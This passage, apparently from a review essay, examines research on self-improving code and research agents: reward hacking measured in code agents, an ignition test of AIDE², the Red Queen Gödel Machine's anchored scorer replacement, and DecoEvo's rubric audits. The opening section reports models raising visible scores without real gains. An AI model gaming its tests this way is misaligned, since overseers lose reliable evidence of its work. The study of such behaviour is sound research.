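*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, published earlier in 2026 by four of the five AIDE² authors, reports a bleaker result. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps optimizing kernels and contest algorithms against visible scores. The real score was again speed during model training for kernels, and the result on a full set of hidden test cases for algorithms. In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm ones, the visible score improved but the real score didn't.

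These rates can't be compared directly with the 55% and 32% for AIDE². The earlier study counted any visible gain, however small, and required the real gain to vanish completely. AIDE²'s test ignored speedups of 2% or less but counted even kernels that lost just over half of their gain. The studies also used different models and numbers of steps.

More steps made the problem worse. On the kernel tasks, the figure for visible gains without real ones rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls this figure a rate of reward hacking, but the full paper, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix to *SpecBench*, also describes it as the difference between success on the visible measure and success on the real one. That difference would not equal the rate if some kernels helped in training without running faster in isolation, which might explain why 57.8% is lower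 than the overall kernel rate of 73.8%.

The rise probably occurs because an agent finds the easy, genuine improvements first. After that, exploiting the test becomes easier than improving the code, and each exploit becomes the starting point for later edits. The kernel test in AIDE² allowed only 20 steps, too few to show whether the new agents' lower rate would last through a long search.

Self-checks did not reliably reduce reward hacking. In one variant, the model reviewed its own work for signs of hacking whenever the visible score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% for algorithms. The review changed neither the visible score nor the rule for keeping a candidate, so the search could still select exploits the model failed to recognise.

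### Is the new agent a better improver?

In the eight-day run, the production agent built by human engineers proposed every rewrite. The new agents did only the research tasks on which the system graded them. They did not design their successors, although the term "recursive self-improvement" suggests that they would.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the stronger claim separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and the production agent in charge for another three. In all six runs, the agent in charge started by rewriting version 47. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. Grades approached their final level after about 20 steps with version 47 in charge, compared with about 40 with the production agent. Three runs each are too few to tell whether this difference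 was luck, and more runs would have cost too much. The researchers call the result inconclusive and claim only that version 47 was not obviously worse at the job.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better in a similar comparison. Progress soon slowed in the version where its original agent made all the changes, and the version where improved agents edited themselves overtook it. But the original agent was deliberately simple, so it was much easier to beat than Weco's production agent.

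Weco also tested its own product. It built the starting agent and the production agent used for comparison, chose the tasks that guided selection, and ran the outside benchmarks. Tam and colleagues provide an outside test of the original AIDE, the 2025 agent that AIDE²'s starting agent is based on, but not of the new versions. Their own hand-designed agent beat AIDE by 22% on average across two benchmarks when both had at most 100 attempts per task.

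The main run and both sides of the ignition test all ended near 0.78, so the agents may be approaching the limit of what these tasks can measure. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a common problem with fixed tests, because improvement stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. It presents a method in which the scorer changes during the search.

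## Improving the scorer along with the agent: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed scorer stops being useful once every candidate scores well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) gives an example from an automated search for agents that are better at writing scientific papers. The same unchanged reviewer graded every version of the agent. By the end it accepted all 75 of the agent's papers, so its verdicts could no longer be used to tell whether a new version was better.

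Letting the scorer change freely creates a different problem. If an agent scored 50% under the old scorer and 60% under a new one, the agent may have improved or the new scorer may be more lenient, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, in a plain-language account of the work, compare this to exchanging a ceiling for a system with no floor.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, developed at Cambridge, Nvidia and other institutions, allows the scorer to change only at set points, and only if the new scorer does better on a ground-truth anchor. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must constantly adapt just to keep up with competitors that are adapting too.

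### Frozen scorers and a fixed anchor

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code. It chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. Each archive entry contains a generator and a scorer, which can share code.

The search runs in periods, called epochs:

1. The system freezes one scorer, which grades every generator until the period ends.
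2. Edits to the archive produce new scorers as well as new generators. The system tests these challengers on the anchor, but they don't yet grade any generator.
3. At the end of the period, the scorer with the best result on the anchor takes over. A tie keeps the current one.
4. If the scorer has changed, the system deletes every score that the old one gave.

| Generator | Scorer | Anchor for the scorer |
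|---|---|---|
| Paper writer | Paper reviewer | Conference decisions to accept or reject papers |
| Proof writer | Proof grader | Human grades for olympiad proofs |
| Coder | Code reviewer | Proposed code changes that people accepted or rejected |

The anchor checks only the scorers. Papers and proofs have no benchmark of their own, so their writers depend entirely on the frozen scorer. The coder also has to pass ordinary tests, which stay the same throughout.

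### A cautious rule for promotion

A challenger that has judged only a few anchor examples may have been lucky. The system therefore ranks scorers by a lower bound on their accuracy:

$$BB_\epsilon = I_\epsilon^{-1}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

S and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts on the anchor, and I⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized incomplete beta function. With ε set to 0.05, as in these experiments, the formula gives the value that the scorer's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, assuming that every accuracy was equally likely beforehand. Here is a hypothetical contest between three scorers:

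| Scorer | Correct verdicts | Raw accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scorer | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.69 |
| Challenger A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Challenger B | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.80 |

Challenger A has a perfect record but too little evidence behind it, so B takes over.

The bound also rises when a scorer is tested more. A scorer that is right 80% of the time has a bound of 0.62 after 20 verdicts and 0.69 after 50. A challenger can therefore win just because the search tested it more. This seems to have happened in one of the coding runs, where the first replacement kept the original reviewer's design and Iacob and colleagues attribute its higher score to additional evidence. The rule also doesn't require a significant difference, so one extra correct verdict out of 50 is enough to win.

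### Why old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer judges 20 papers from each of two writers, and then a better reviewer replaces it and judges 10 more from each.

| | Accepted by old reviewer | Accepted by new reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 21 of 30 |
| Writer B | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

The new reviewer accepts B's papers twice as often as A's, but A still leads on the totals. At these rates, B would catch up only after the new reviewer had judged 20 papers from each. That might take a long time, because the search focuses mostly on entries that already score well. Deleting the old verdicts puts B ahead immediately.

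The system keeps everything that didn't depend on the old scorer, such as test results. It can also keep the papers and have the new reviewer grade them, so the writer doesn't have to produce them again. It regrades an entry only when the search returns to it.

In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings before and after the scorer was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new scorer had hardly any influence. Keeping old scores also let the search bring back a reviewer it had already replaced. When the old scores were deleted, the correlation settled well below 1 in all three domains, although the strongest line of descent usually survived.

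It's less clear that deletion leads to better scorers. In runs with Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller Nvidia model, the final reviewer agreed with 95.0% of the anchor's verdicts when the system deleted old scores and 92.9% when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. A reviewer that never changed agreed with only 78.2%.

### Why replacements become rarer

Each new scorer has to regrade old work, and in the worst case all of it. If the scorer changed after every evaluation in a run of 1,000, the system would do 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 regradings, or about 500,000. If the scorer can change only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 evaluations, the total is at most 1,023. With this doubling schedule, the number of regradings never exceeds twice the number of evaluations, however long the run.

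The schedule also gives later scorers, which should be better, more time to guide the search. But the main runs had 12,288 evaluations and the last doubling point falls at 8,192, so the scorer stayed fixed for the final third of each run. If the generator began to exploit a weakness in the scorer during that time, the system couldn't correct it.

### Coding: a cheaper search and a small gain

The main baseline uses the same search method but never changes its scorer. Both systems ran once per domain, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting.

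On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the baseline selected coders by test results alone, while the Red Queen system added a code reviewer. The Red Queen system's best coder solved 71.7% of the 166 held-out exercises, compared with 69.9% for the baseline. That is a difference of three exercises (119 against 116), which could easily be chance.

The saving in computation is larger. The Red Queen system passed the baseline's result with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. Testing a coder takes many steps of editing and running code, whereas the reviewer needs only one call to the model. Edits could also help both roles at once, and 90% of the accepted ones changed code the coder and reviewer shared. Many were ordinary engineering, such as one in the best coder's history that raised the limit on tool calls from 16 to 40 per task. Each system was run only once, though, so the saving also depends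 on how early each search happened to find its best coder.

An October 2026 revision of the paper adds DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark. The Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks.

The revision also checks whether reviewers that do better on the anchor are better at judging the code the search produces. Seven reviewers succeeded the original one.

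| Reviewers, in order of first use | Anchor score | Accepted code that passed the tests | Accepted code that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.19–0.22 | 89–100% | 82–100% |
| Sixth | 0.36 | 92% | 92% |
| Seventh | 0.48 | 35% | 21% |

The first six accepted almost everything, so they gave the search very little information. The seventh could tell good code from bad, though not very well. About 75% of the code it judged passed the tests. Keeping only the code it accepted would raise that to 83%, but would also discard most of the correct code.

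The search created its winning coder before the fourth of 11 replacements, while the reviewers were still accepting nearly everything, so their verdicts can hardly explain the coder's success. If its two-task lead isn't luck, improvements to shared code are a more likely cause.

### Paper writing: a large gain by the panel's measure

The paper writer works from the titles and abstracts of real papers. Four fixed reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer. One reviewer was a prompt from the company Sakana AI, and the other three came from HyperAgents (an earlier self-improving system), the baseline, and the Red Queen search. The table shows the percentage of papers that each reviewer accepted.

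| Writer | Search tokens | Sakana | HyperAgents | Baseline | Red Queen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.5 million | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, early | 44.6 million | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, late | 221.8 million | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

At about the same cost, the Red Queen writer's average was 1.78 times the baseline's. Searching for five times as long added less than two points. The Red Queen writer still leads when the reviewer that evolved with it is excluded, averaging 42.0%, or 43.7% with the longer search, against the baseline's 25.7%.

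However, the baseline writer learned from the Sakana reviewer, which accepted only 13% of human papers and 1% of the writer's own. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything gives the writer little information about which papers are better. The Red Queen writer may have done better because its reviewer gave more useful verdicts, and that reviewer may not have needed to change during the search. A stronger baseline would use a fixed reviewer with a reasonable acceptance rate from the start.

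It is also unclear what acceptance means. No people judged the papers, and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the writers. The edits that led to the best writer set a longer target length, fixed badly formatted output and told the writer to keep its claims within the evidence. None let it run an experiment. The panel's verdicts therefore measure how sound a paper looks, and I wouldn't treat them as evidence of better science.

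### Correcting a reviewer's bias

The baseline's reviewer accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. It accepted 45 of 100 human papers, 64 of 100 from the baseline writer and 86 of 100 from the late Red Queen writer. This couldn't show up on the anchor because the anchor contained only conference papers. Its mix of accept and reject decisions also favoured lenient reviewers.

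To correct the bias, the system collects the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The October revision gives this score for a reviewer:

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r$$

Here p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of weak anchor papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 0.5. In the paper's first version, the collected papers guided the search for new reviewers but didn't count in the decision to replace the current reviewer.

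| Reviewer | Agreement with conference decisions | Human papers accepted | Late Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 45% | 86% |
| Red Queen, corrected | 80% | 32% | 31% |

The corrected reviewer accepts human papers and the late writer's papers at nearly the same rate, but its agreement with the conferences is eight points lower. An edit made before the first replacement had already told reviewers to require a clear contribution, sound methods and supported claims, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. The correction only caused the search to choose a reviewer with that instruction.

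Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has checked that. Measuring the bias would require independent ratings of the same papers, as with self-preference in the essay experiment. The method also counts every former reviewer's acceptance of a machine-written paper as a mistake, so if the writer learned to write good papers, the system would train its reviewers to reject them.

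### Proof writing: a narrow result

Three graders marked each system's proofs for 20 olympiad problems on the usual scale from 0 to 7. The strongest competitor was a proof-writing system designed by hand for the 2025 IMO. The last column leaves out the grader that evolved with the Red Queen proof writer.

| Proof writer | Average score | At least 6 points | Full credit | Average from the other two graders |
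|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 4.08 |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% | 3.60 |
| Red Queen, early | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% | 3.63 |
| Red Queen, late | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% | 4.03 |

The early Red Queen writer only matched the baseline. The late writer had the highest average score, but the hand-built system still led on full-credit proofs. The late writer's lead on that average also depends on its own grader, which gave it 4.95 when the others gave it 3.85 and 4.20. Without that grader, the late writer falls just behind the hand-built system.

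The Red Queen grader may be more accurate. On held-out proofs with human grades, it was 9% more accurate than earlier self-improving systems, and it surpassed the baseline's best grader with a third as much search. But the proof writer may also have learned what this grader tends to overrate. Human grades for the new proofs would show whether this happened.

### What the anchor can teach

The instructions the search produced only partly fit the University of Cambridge's account of the project, which describes a test that gets harder as the agent improves. The proof grader's first rewrite made it conservative, but its largest gain came from a later edit instructing it to be more generous with terse proofs and standard results. On Polyglot, each new code reviewer had narrower grounds for rejecting code than the one before. The promotion rule rewards agreement with the anchor, so scorers become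 more lenient if the people behind the anchor were more lenient than the current scorer.

The anchor therefore limits what a scorer can learn, because conference decisions are imperfect and a reviewer that copied them perfectly would copy their errors too. Iacob and colleagues suggest adding other objectives, such as the correction for machine-written papers, and keeping the anchor as a safeguard. The guarantees they prove for the search hold only within each period, while the scorer is fixed. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also evolves the measure of success along with an agent's skills, and also relies on known answers to keep the measure reliable.

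The developers call these results preliminary because the searches were short. Longer searches will be expensive, since checking agents on validation tasks used about two-thirds of the tokens in the main runs. In one paper-reviewing experiment, GPT-5.5 proposed the edits and a cheaper model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, did the reviewing. Performance stayed close to GPT-5.5 alone at about one-thirteenth of the token cost. Nicholas Lane, who supervises the Cambridge team, warned against overstating this result, and nobody has shown that it holds for code or proofs.

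### Separate scores for the solver and the rubric writer

Many tasks have no trusted verdicts to check the scorer against. *DecoEvo* (2026) tries to improve a scorer without them by evolving two sets of written instructions, one for a solver that answers questions and one for a rubric writer that produces criteria for grading the answers.

Choosing the rubric changes under which the solver scores highest favours easy rubrics. Suppose one change to a medical rubric requires the answer to name a warning sign, which the solver does 40% of the time, and another requires a polite tone, which the solver always uses. The solver would score higher under the second change, although it would learn more from the first.

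DecoEvo therefore uses two audits, rather than the solver's total score, to guide changes to the rubric writer. One checks whether the rubric covers the task's requirements. The other takes pairs of answers with almost equal rubric scores, has a judge choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the rubric, and checks whether the rubric can distinguish them. A change also has to pass a check on separate examples.

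The table shows results on HealthBench with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The last column shows how closely the generated criteria match the benchmark's own rubrics, which the system had no access to while it was learning.

| Method | Tokens | HealthBench score | Match with official rubrics (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric writer | 22.1 million | 41.7 | 44.6 |
| Fixed rubric writer, more computation | 41.7 million | 42.1 | Not reported |
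| Rubric changes chosen by the solver's score | 41.7 million | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Audit findings sent straight to the solver | 41.2 million | 43.7 | Not reported |
| DecoEvo | 41.7 million | 45.3 | 56.9 |

Choosing rubrics by the solver's score worked worse than leaving the rubric writer unchanged. The solver's official score rose and then fell, but it still scored 89.1 on its own rubrics at the end, which is an example of the missing floor. Sending the audit findings straight to the solver produced more than half of DecoEvo's gain, so much of the benefit comes from finding the solver's weaknesses, whether or not the rubric writer changes.

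DecoEvo beat the fixed rubric writer on all five benchmarks with all three models, by an average of 1.7 to 3.1 points depending on the model. These gains are modest, but they are more reliable than the Red Queen results because each setting was run five times. The models, GPT-4o and two small Qwen3 models, are well behind current ones. As with the rubric-trained medical models, a higher HealthBench score doesn't establish that readers would prefer the answers.

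Without an anchor, DecoEvo has the same weakness as RubricArmor, because the same model answers the questions, writes the rubrics and carries out the audits. If the model misses the importance of a warning sign, neither audit is likely to reveal the gap. In the Red Queen system, a human verdict on the anchor could reveal it, if the anchor includes such a case.
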